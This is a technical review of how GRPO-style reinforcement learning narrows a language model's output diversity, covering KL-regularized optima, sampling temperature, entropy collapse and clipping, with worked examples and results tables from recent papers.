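*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested whether training favors correct proofs that the model was already likely to write. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, on about 9,600 theorems with 32 rollouts each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the rollouts by their probability under the original model, then checked whether training had raised the probability of each correct one. The likelier a correct proof had been, the more often its probability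 rose, and the rarest correct proofs almost never gained. The trained model did better than the original from pass@1 to pass@16 but worse at large k, in tests with up to 512 samples.

Every proof in the comparison had already turned up in a rollout, and GRPO gives each correct rollout in a group the same advantage whether it is common or rare. He and colleagues therefore suspect a bias in the optimizer rather than the GRPO objective. Another possible explanation is that similar proofs reinforce each other. A typical proof resembles many others in its group, so their updates also raise its probability, while an unusual proof may benefit only from its own update. Lochab and colleagues apply the logit formula to clusters of answers that share a strategy, which would produce this pattern.

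The proposed remedy, called an unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the most likely proof in the group. Rare correct proofs then have a larger advantage than common ones. Wrong proofs still get zero, and the program still skips groups whose proofs were all correct or all wrong before the adjustment.

Making two or three update passes over each batch, instead of one, also helped. Likely proofs seem to reach GRPO's limit on probability changes in the first pass, so later passes act on the unlikely ones. The extra passes slow training and may make it less stable.

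| Model | Training theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two update passes | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

These counts cover the 32 attempts per theorem during a single run through the training set, so each model was seeing the theorems for the first time. The three modified versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong as ordinary GRPO's, so part of their gain may come from that, although the paper reports that the stronger penalty alone didn't improve pass@k by much. With the unlikeliness reward, pass@1 and pass@2 were slightly worse. The changes all affected what the model learned from proofs it had already sampled, and none added exploration noise.

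Sinha and colleagues correct for frequency more directly, by dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains eight with answer A, two with answer B and six that are wrong. Each A then gets a reward of 2, each B gets 8 and each wrong answer gets 0. The group mean is 2, so training doesn't push A up or down, but it pushes B up strongly. When outcomes earn equal rewards before the correction, this moves their probabilities toward equality.

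They tested the method on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good target regions. Ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region, even with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The corrected version covered all four. The correction helped less in a four-dimensional version of the task. The method also needs a way to tell when two rollouts reached the same outcome, which is easy for a position on a grid but much harder for an essay or a proof.

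### Chance can pick the winner

Feedback widens a lead, but no behavior needs to start with one, because random sampling can create it. If a model always gives one of four correct answers, each equally likely, then each answer appears four times on average in a group of 16 rollouts. But all four appear exactly four times in only about 1.5% of groups.

These accidents matter when the group also contains wrong answers. Suppose two correct answers, A and B, each have a probability of 30%, and a group happens to contain six rollouts of A, three of B and seven wrong ones. All nine correct rollouts have the same advantage, so A gets twice as much total reinforcement as B. A is then more likely than B in the next group.

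Lochab and colleagues simulated this with a small softmax policy in which three of the possible outputs were correct. Even when the outputs began with equal probabilities, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary correct output. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes a proof for a similar case with several equally good options and one bad one. The proof covers GRPO and REINFORCE, an older method that, in its simplest form, raises each sampled output's probability in proportion to its reward. Without a KL penalty, and with a small enough learning rate, both methods eventually put all the probability on a single good option. The result holds with probability 1, but it concerns unlimited training, so it is weak evidence about a run of a few thousand updates.

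*Rate or Fate?* and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar both compare this process to genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene takes over a small population by luck, without being any better. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, the random part of the update is proportional to 1/√G, where G is the number of rollouts, so going from 16 rollouts to 64 halves it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that this sampling noise doesn't add variety and often speeds up the takeover.

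GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, removes the drift only when every rollout in the group has the same reward. If a model is always right, plain REINFORCE still gives each sampled answer a reward of 1 and raises its probability, so the model keeps drifting. GRPO subtracts the mean of 1 and makes no update. When a group mixes correct and incorrect rollouts, the correct ones all get the same positive advantage, so the correct answer sampled more often is reinforced more and the drift continues.

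Drift under GRPO therefore slows as accuracy rises. When the model is right 95% of the time, about 56% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one mistake. At 99% accuracy, only about 15% do. A real run may well end before the model always gives the same answer.

The losing answers also become harder to recover once they almost never appear in a group. A language model can still recover them, because success on other prompts can make a behavior more likely on a prompt where the model never samples it, as in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible, which is too strong for a language model.

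### What a KL penalty aims for

A KL penalty changes the picture, because it gives the training objective a single best policy. If b is the weight of the penalty, the optimum is

optimal probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / b)

The objective is the average reward minus b times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. This equals a constant minus b times the policy's KL divergence from the distribution above, so the objective is highest when the policy matches that distribution. Under this optimal policy, the odds between any two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / b).

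When two answers earn the same reward, the multiplier is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them for any value of b. The earlier model started with its two correct answers at 50% and 10%, or 5 to 1. With that model as the reference, the optimum approaches 83% and 17% as b approaches zero, which is the same ratio. Without a penalty, feedback had pushed the second answer down to 3%.

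When the rewards differ even slightly, the result depends heavily on b. The table shows how much a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds.

| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.04 | 12 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |

*DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty weight of 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, that standard deviation is below 1, so the division makes the multiplier even larger.

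GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this formula to argue more broadly that training often loses variety because it correctly solves the problem developers set. Their International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argues that the best policy would often concentrate on one type of output, even with perfect optimization and unlimited computing power.

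GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the optimum can have one mode or several under either version of the KL penalty. Reverse KL, the usual version, averages over the outputs of the policy in training, and many researchers expect it to pick out one mode. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, and they expect it to cover every mode. The number of modes depends more on the weight of the penalty, the differences in reward and the reference model's probabilities than on which version is used. With equal rewards, neither version raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to that of a common one.

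Small simulations matched the formula. In one, two types of output had rewards of 0.75 and 1, but the reference model was about 6.7 times less likely to produce the higher-reward type. The formula predicts that the optimum switches to that type when b falls below about 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between b = 0.15 and b = 0.10. In another simulation, one of two equally rewarded answers was 15 times as likely as the other, both before and after training. The lead didn't grow, so in this simple setting the penalty prevented the feedback that increases such a lead when there is no penalty.

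The phrase "designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong when rewards are equal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as b approaches zero, the optimum becomes the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. This policy neither adds nor removes variety among the correct answers, so it is lopsided only if the original model's correct answers already were.

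Dymetman's explanation for the loss of variety is that a real model can usually only approximate the optimum. In one example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, he compares two imperfect policies. One is right 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When the penalty weight b is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective because its gain in accuracy outweighs its loss of variety.

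### Changing the target

The fix that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), and it changes the rewards so that the optimum treats good outputs equally. The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good rollouts in a batch, the program picks the one that the reference model finds likeliest, called the anchor. Every other good rollout y then gets

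new reward = anchor's reward + b × log(reference probability of anchor / reference probability of y)

In the running example, the anchor is the answer with a reference probability of 50%. The other correct answer's reward rises from 1 to 1 + b × log 5, or about 1.064 when b is 0.04. This bonus exactly cancels the 5 to 1 gap in reference probability, so both answers are equally likely at the optimum. The paper reports that MARA improved both quality and diversity in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

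MARA ignores differences in reward above its threshold, so a developer who cares about the difference between good and excellent answers has to set the threshold high. It also works on sampled rollouts, so a good answer that the model never samples gets no bonus.

The threshold matters more for image generators, whose learned reward models rarely give two images exactly the same score. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same optimum for images. If one image has the highest reward, the optimum puts all its probability on that image as b approaches zero. If a reward model scores one breed of dog slightly higher for no meaningful reason, nearly every picture could therefore end up showing that breed. The paper adds that training computes the penalty only on images that the current model generates, so the penalty does nothing to bring back a type of image that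 has stopped appearing.

### What noise can and can't change

Exploration noise can weaken the feedback by making the model sample its answers more evenly. If the running example is treated as a single choice and sampled at a temperature of 2, the three options come up about 43%, 19% and 38% of the time, instead of 50%, 10% and 40%. If the program then updates the ordinary policy on these rollouts without correcting for the temperature, the two correct answers' logits rise in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1 rather than 5 to 1, so the more common one still pulls ahead, but more slowly.

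The effect of noise on drift is less clear. Noise that keeps rare answers in the group delays their disappearance, but noise that causes more mistakes also produces more mixed groups, where drift continues. Larger groups address drift more directly because they make each update less random without making the answers worse.

In the formula, the optimum depends only on the rewards, the reference model and b, so adding noise when sampling rollouts doesn't change it. More noise could change how quickly a run approaches the optimum, and a run that stops early may keep more variety than the formula predicts. To change the optimum, a developer has to change one of those three quantities or add a term to the objective.

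An entropy bonus is such a term, even though people often describe it as a way to encourage exploration. Without a KL penalty, it makes equally rewarded answers equally likely at the optimum. When rewards differ, it has the same weakness as the KL penalty, and the multipliers in the table apply with b as the weight of the bonus. Lochab and colleagues reject it because it also raises the probability of wrong answers. Their method instead gives extra weight to the less likely correct rollouts without changing the total push toward correct answers. On AIME 2024, it raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points over GRPO.

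## What does sampling temperature change when a language model is trained?

Temperature is the easiest source of exploration noise to adjust in a language model, because a developer can change it without altering the model or the reward. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Some of these tokens begin a useful new approach, and others spoil an otherwise good answer. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much of the text after the unlikely token must be correct for the answer to succeed.

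### Rare first steps and long answers

When there are only two possible tokens, sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose a useful first token has a probability of 0.01 at T = 1 and the other token has 0.99, so the odds are 1 to 99. At T = 1.5, the odds become about 1 to 21, and the useful token's probability rises to about 0.045.

Suppose also that every later token must be correct, and that each correct token has a probability of 0.999 at T = 1, again with only one alternative. At T = 1.5, that probability falls to about 0.990. The table shows the probability of sampling the whole behavior.

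| Tokens after the first | One rollout, T = 1 | One rollout, T = 1.5 | At least one in 16, T = 1 | At least one in 16, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0098 | 0.037 | 15% | 45% |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 9% | 0.5% |

The higher temperature makes the behavior almost four times as likely with 20 more tokens, but about 20 times less likely with 500. The behavior is equally likely at both temperatures at about 167 tokens. The best single temperature is about 2 for the short behavior and 1.05 for the long one. A high temperature therefore helps a model discover short deviations but can make long ones much less likely.

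The damage can be worse than this because a real token has many thousands of alternatives. If 1,000 wrong tokens equally share the 0.1% chance of a mistake, T = 1.5 raises that chance to about 9%, compared with 1% when there is only one wrong token. Even the 20-token behavior is then less likely at T = 1.5 than at T = 1.

Real models often recover from mistakes, whereas the example treats every wrong token as fatal. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 48.4% at a temperature of 0.6 and 45.4% at 1.0. If every wrong token were fatal, accuracy would have fallen far more on answers of that length.

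### Which temperature should the update use?

GRPO's update needs the probability of every sampled token. After sampling at T = 1.5, the program can compute these probabilities at either T = 1.5 or T = 1.

If training uses a temperature of 1.5 both to sample rollouts and to compute token probabilities for the update, the update matches the rollouts, and training improves the model as it behaves at that temperature. Developers often run the finished model at a lower temperature, so the policy they improve differs somewhat from the one they later use.

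If the program computes the update at T = 1, the rollouts come from one policy and the update applies to another. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that this makes the training off-policy. In the example, the useful first token turns up about 4.5 times as often at T = 1.5 as at T = 1, so without a correction it gets about 4.5 times as much reinforcement for the same advantage. Mistakes that the higher temperature makes more common are overrepresented too.

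The usual correction multiplies a token's contribution by its probability at T = 1 divided by its actual sampling probability. For the useful token, this weight is 0.01/0.045, or about 0.22, which cancels the 4.5-fold increase in how often it is sampled. If the advantages don't change, the average reinforcement is then the same as with sampling at T = 1. But it comes in smaller, more frequent amounts, so a short run is less likely to miss the behavior altogether.

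This correction works only if the program records probabilities after applying the sampling temperature. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) keeps the update at T = 1 while varying the sampling temperature, and warns that its software by default records probabilities before applying the temperature. The weights are then wrong, and the error grows as the sampling temperature falls further below 1. In one experiment in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), which sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, both the sampling and training programs left the temperature out of their probabilities. A ratio computed from these probabilities starts at about 1 whatever the sampling temperature, so it does not reveal that they differ from the probabilities actually used for sampling.

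Even correct weights can make training unstable. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) proves that the average squared weight is smallest at T = 1 and grows as the temperature moves further from 1. If every position behaved as in the example, the average squared weight for a whole answer at T = 1.5 would be about 1.2 with 20 later tokens and 58 with 500. A few rollouts would then dominate the update. The paper's method caps the weights, which makes training more stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected. Weighting each token separately also keeps the weights small, but ignores how the temperature changed the preceding text.

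A developer can avoid the mismatch by building the higher temperature into the model. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with models whose entropy had collapsed during training. They trained each model to reproduce its own token probabilities at T = 1.2, then resumed ordinary reinforcement learning. For comparison, they resumed training without this step, either at the usual temperature or with rollouts sampled at 1.2.

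| Continued training | 4B model, average accuracy | 4B model, pass@8 | 8B model, average accuracy | 8B model, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual temperature | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| Rollouts at 1.2 | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Temperature built into the model | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

Sampling at temperature 1.2 alone achieved about 70% of the gain in average accuracy, but only a third to a half of the gain in pass@8. This is weak evidence that the mismatch matters, because three of the five test sets have only 30 problems each, and solving one more of those problems raises the pass@8 average by 0.7 points.

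### What truncated sampling removes

Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens, which reduces the risk of sampling at high temperatures. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

However, it also means that some useful tokens can't appear in any rollout. In the example, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 removes the useful first token, because its rival alone has a probability of 0.99. The chance of discovering the behavior falls to zero, so taking more rollouts doesn't help. If the program applies the temperature before the cutoff, a temperature above about 1.56 brings the token back. A temperature of 1.5 isn't enough, because the rival still has a probability of about 0.955. Updates from other prompts can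 still make the token more likely, but while the cutoff removes it, rollouts from this prompt can't earn a reward for using it.

Truncation also creates a small mismatch. With a cutoff of 0.95, the program samples each remaining token with up to 1.05 times its ordinary probability, but an update that ignores the cutoff uses the ordinary probability. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this cutoff with a temperature of 1.0 when training models to write code.

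### Experiments with fixed temperatures

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares training temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. The researchers trained their 7-billion-parameter model at each temperature with GRPO on mathematics problems, with no KL penalty. They then tested every version at a temperature of 0.6 on mathematics and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
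|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The middle temperature did best on all four sets, but it beat a temperature of 1.0 by only 0.1 points on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024 it led by 2.3 points, which is more than the test's sampling error would usually produce. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each AIME 2024 score, which doesn't include variation between repeated training runs.

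The paper's rule of thumb is to choose a temperature T that keeps the temperature-adjusted entropy near 0.3. Temperature-adjusted entropy is the average entropy of the token probabilities after dividing the logits by T. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 91% and 9% has an entropy of 0.3. Entropy varies across positions because real models are nearly certain of the next token at most positions and much less certain at a few.

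At a temperature of 0.6, the adjusted entropy began at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2. At 0.85 it rose from about 0.26 to 0.38, and at 1.0 it fell from about 0.4 to 0.22, so a high temperature alone does not stop entropy collapse. Early in training, rewards at 1.0 were about 3–4% lower than at 0.85, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this pushed the model toward safer choices. Because entropy rose or fell while the temperature stayed fixed, a developer who wanted to hold it at 0.3 would have to adjust the temperature during training.

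An entropy target is more useful than a fixed temperature for comparing models, because the same temperature produces different amounts of randomness in different models. *Nemotron-Cascade* tested temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Higher temperatures gave better accuracy, unlike in the mathematics experiment, where 0.85 had beaten 1.0. Higher temperatures also made training less stable and could cause what the paper calls an entropy explosion, in which token choices become more and more random. The final code training still used a temperature of 1.0.

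Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, found only a small benefit from a much larger change in temperature. They trained models with GRPO at a temperature of either 0.3 or 1.2, using four rollouts per prompt, and tested both at 0.6. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the higher training temperature raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 67.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 65.1% to 66.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. In the 14B model's training curves, 1.2 led by 5.2 points on AIME 2024 and 6.7 on AIME 2025, but after full training these leads were only 0.5 and 0.8. Either the higher temperature mainly sped up learning, or the scores on these small test sets are unstable.

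Mixing temperatures within a group worked better. The TGRL method samples one rollout at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2. It uses all four rewards to compute the advantages but updates the model only on the three higher-temperature rollouts. If the low-temperature rollout fails and the other three succeed, each of those three has an advantage of about 0.58, whereas four successful rollouts would have given no signal. The mixed groups raised average accuracy to 68.2% and 67.8%. The full method, which also concentrates the update on tokens whose probabilities change most between the two temperatures, reached 69.4% and 70.2%.

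### Changing the temperature during an answer

A single temperature applies the same compromise to every token. In the 500-token example, sampling only the first token at T = 1.5 and the rest at T = 1 raises the behavior's probability to 0.027, more than four times its probability when every token is sampled at T = 1.

Exploratory annealed decoding, the method in *Let It Calm*, starts each answer hot and cools it as the answer gets longer. Its temperature at token t is

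T(t) = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

where T_max is the starting temperature, T_min is the lowest temperature allowed, and d controls how slowly the answer cools. The researchers set T_max to 1.2. They used a T_min of 0.1 for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 0.8 for one with 7 billion, because very low temperatures could lead the larger model to plausible but wrong solutions. They also keep the temperature at 1 during any stock opening phrases.

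The value of d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, because answers tend to get longer. With d at 25, the temperature given by the formula falls below 1 after about 5 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 19. After 100 training steps, this takes about 96 and 390 tokens, respectively. Early in training, the method therefore makes most of a long answer much less random than ordinary sampling would.

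In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, annealing gave two Qwen models and a Llama model a higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The advantage shrank when the researchers raised the number of rollouts per prompt to 16. Annealing kept its lead on worst@16, a stricter measure based on the worst of 16 answers, only with the capped weights.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAMPO, a method for learning the temperature from rewards. For each training step, TAMPO chooses one temperature from a list of candidates. After the rollouts are scored, it computes how likely each one would have been at every candidate temperature. It then favors temperatures that make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and avoids those that make rollouts with negative advantages more likely. This needs no extra rollouts, but it can evaluate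 temperatures only on behaviors that have already appeared. In the two-token example, TAMPO would favor a temperature near 2 after a successful rollout with 20 later tokens, and one near 1.05 after a successful rollout with 500.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, let the temperature change at every token. Their method, IntroLLM, adds a small network that reads the model's internal state and either keeps the current temperature or draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The same reward trains this network and the language model. The program computes each token's probability at the temperature used to sample it.

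The experiments compared these methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on the MATH dataset with eight rollouts per prompt. Accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and pass@8 is reported for three of them.

| Method | 1.7B, average accuracy | 1.7B, pass@8 | 4B, average accuracy | 4B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
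| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

Annealing did no better on average accuracy than a fixed temperature of 1.2, and TAMPO did slightly worse. In tests by Lin and colleagues, however, TAMPO averaged 68.0% on the 14B model, compared with 67.0% for GRPO at a temperature of 1.2.

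IntroLLM had the best average in every column, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from training. Each method also used its own temperature strategy during testing, so IntroLLM's extra network was still setting temperatures then. On the 4B model, IntroLLM's 4.3-point lead over TAMPO in pass@8 also comes from solving only a few more problems: two on AIME, two on AMC, and six of the 500 from MATH.

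The method worked best when it did not have to change the temperature at every token. On the 4B model, a version that drew a new temperature at every token averaged 47.9% on three benchmarks, while one that chose a single temperature per prompt averaged 49.4%. The full method, which can leave the temperature unchanged, averaged 50.8%. Training the 1.7B model took about 3 hours 29 minutes, compared with 3 hours 5 minutes for ordinary GRPO.

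### Rounding errors and mismatched software

Rounding also affects which tokens a model samples. Higher entropy from rounding doesn't necessarily mean better exploration, because more random mistakes also raise entropy.

The 4-bit rounding in QeRL can plausibly aid exploration, since it flattens the token probabilities and, unlike temperature, can change which token ranks first. The random vector that QeRL adds is closer to deliberate exploration, since each draw changes the token probabilities in a different way. Neither has to corrupt the update, as long as the program computes it with the same rounding and random vector used to generate the rollouts.

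Developers may instead round only the model that writes the rollouts, usually to save time. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* studies a common arrangement in which the training program keeps the weights in the 16-bit format BF16 and the sampling program rounds them to 8 bits. The rounded model may sample some tokens that the original would not, but the update is calculated as if the original model had written the rollouts. Unless the program corrects for the difference, this biases the update in the same way as an unrecorded temperature.

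Small differences between sampling and training software mostly corrupt the update, because they are too small and haphazard to help a model discover much. Raising the temperature to 1.5 in the two-token example changes the log-probability of each later token by about 0.009, similar to the software gap of 0.0122 in *Relax*. But the temperature's changes all go the same way, and over 500 tokens they make the correct continuation about 88 times less likely. Rounding errors that are independent and equally likely to go either way would mostly cancel, typically changing the answer's probability by about a third. They also do little to make rare tokens more likely, whereas the higher temperature makes the useful first token 4.5 times as likely. Removing most of the gap in *Relax* did not noticeably lower the final rewards, so there is no sign from that result that the mismatch had been helping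 the model explore.

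## Why does a language model's randomness run out, and does preserving it help?

A higher temperature makes a language model's token choices more random, but training usually makes the model more certain of them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 updates without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two-thirds of training.

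Entropy collapse also leaves the model with less to learn from. As token choices narrow, the rollouts in a group become more alike, and in more groups every rollout gets the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical. The method, also called DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

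### A curve linking entropy and score

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted the relation between entropy H and test score R in all their runs without such controls:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. With made-up values of a = 20 and b = 60, the score is 27 at an entropy of 0.5, 38 at 0.1, and 40 at zero, where the curve reaches its maximum of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

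The paper interprets this as the model trading entropy for reward. The fit alone is weak evidence for that, because entropy and score both change quickly at first and then level off, and a smooth curve can relate many pairs of quantities that do so. The paper also says the relation may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an early dip, entropy returned to about that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of ordinary GRPO, so the model didn't have to give up entropy to improve.

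### Why entropy falls

The covariance result of Cui and colleagues explains which updates lower entropy. Take one position in an answer, where token a has probability p(a), and suppose that an update changes its logit by a small amount Δz(a). Raising one logit makes that token more likely and takes probability from all the others. Putting the new probabilities into the formula for entropy gives, approximately,

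change in entropy = −Σ p(a) × (log p(a) − average log p) × Δz(a)

where the average is weighted by probability. The sum is the covariance between log p and Δz. It is positive when the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely, and entropy then falls.

The next step is to put in the changes that training makes. When training follows the gradient of the average reward, each logit changes by η × p(a) × A(a), where η is the step size and A(a) is the token's advantage. This is the same feedback rule that makes common answers gain faster than rare ones. Substituting it gives

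change in entropy = −η × covariance of log p(a) and p(a) × A(a)

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens also have high advantages.

For example, the three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% have an entropy of 0.83. If only the most likely token earns a reward, an update with a step size of 1 moves the probabilities to 74%, 18% and 8%, and entropy falls to 0.73. The formula predicts a fall of 0.09, close to the actual 0.10. If only the rarest token earns a reward, the probabilities become 65%, 25% and 10%, and entropy rises to 0.86. The rise is much smaller than the fall because the model seldom samples the rare token. If that token kept earning the only reward, it would eventually become by far the most likely, and entropy would fall again.

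Likely tokens usually have higher advantages, because a base model's confident choices tend to be right. In on-policy GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and it rose and fell with how fast entropy was dropping. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence predicted correctness better.

The derivation assumes a separate logit for every token in every situation, but real models share weights across tokens and situations. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that includes how much the updates for different tokens overlap. The formula reduces to a simple covariance when the updates don't overlap.

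Jin and colleagues trace most of the collapse in entropy to correct rollouts. These consist mainly of likely tokens, and a positive advantage makes those tokens even more likely. Penalizing incorrect rollouts tends to take probability from likely tokens and spread it among the rest. The model's entropy was 0.015 when they trained it only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.88 when they trained it only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

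### How clipping holds back rare tokens

Under GRPO's usual clipping limit, a batch of rollouts stops reinforcing a token once its probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the model sampled it. *DAPO* points out that this restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% per batch, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. The tokens that did hit the limit had an average probability below 20%.

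DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. Even if a token with a 1% probability appeared in every batch and always earned a reward, it would take about 22 batches to reach 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. A single large update can overshoot the limit, however. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because reducing it could let the probabilities of rare tokens fall to zero.

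*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives these opposite effects, and Jin and colleagues observed them. They started with a model whose entropy was about 0.37 and updated it four times per batch.

| Allowed range of the probability ratio | Entropy after training |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.54 |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 |
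| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 |
| No limits | 0.067 |

Entropy still fell by about four-fifths without clipping, so clipping can speed up the collapse but isn't its root cause. With the usual clipping limits and only one update per batch, entropy ended at 0.12.

Rounding can accidentally shift the limits. Petrenko and colleagues found that training software often rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before computing the ratio, which biases the ratio upward. A token with a 1% probability has a log-probability of about −4.6, where BF16 values are about 0.03 apart, a sixth of the distance to the upper limit. The bias makes rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too soon and penalized tokens reach the lower limit too late, the reverse of what DAPO is designed to do. In one test with Qwen3-8B, entropy collapsed under DAPO but rose after the researchers fixed the rounding and switched to FP16. Software may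 therefore be partly responsible for some reported cases of entropy collapse.

Clip-Higher's benefit to accuracy is harder to measure. DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, while replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward raised it from 42% to 50%. The order of the additions may have affected these gains.

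### Entropy bonuses and covariance methods

The right weight for an entropy bonus is hard to find. Cui and colleagues saw little effect at 0.0001 or 0.001, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't beat other methods. A KL penalty toward the original model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

A bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target avoids a fixed weight, but the developer has to choose the target. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found this approach flexible in long training runs but sensitive to the choice of target.

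A bonus acts at every position, even where more randomness wouldn't be useful. Cui and colleagues propose methods that change the update for only a few tokens. Each token's score is the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the batch average, multiplied by the amount by which its advantage exceeds the average. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

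Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-scoring tokens, equal to 0.02% of the batch, out of the update. KL-Cov instead penalizes changes to the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for a 7B model, or 0.02% for a 32B model. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
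| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy leveled off under GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times as high. Clip-Higher also raised entropy, but training with it later became unstable.

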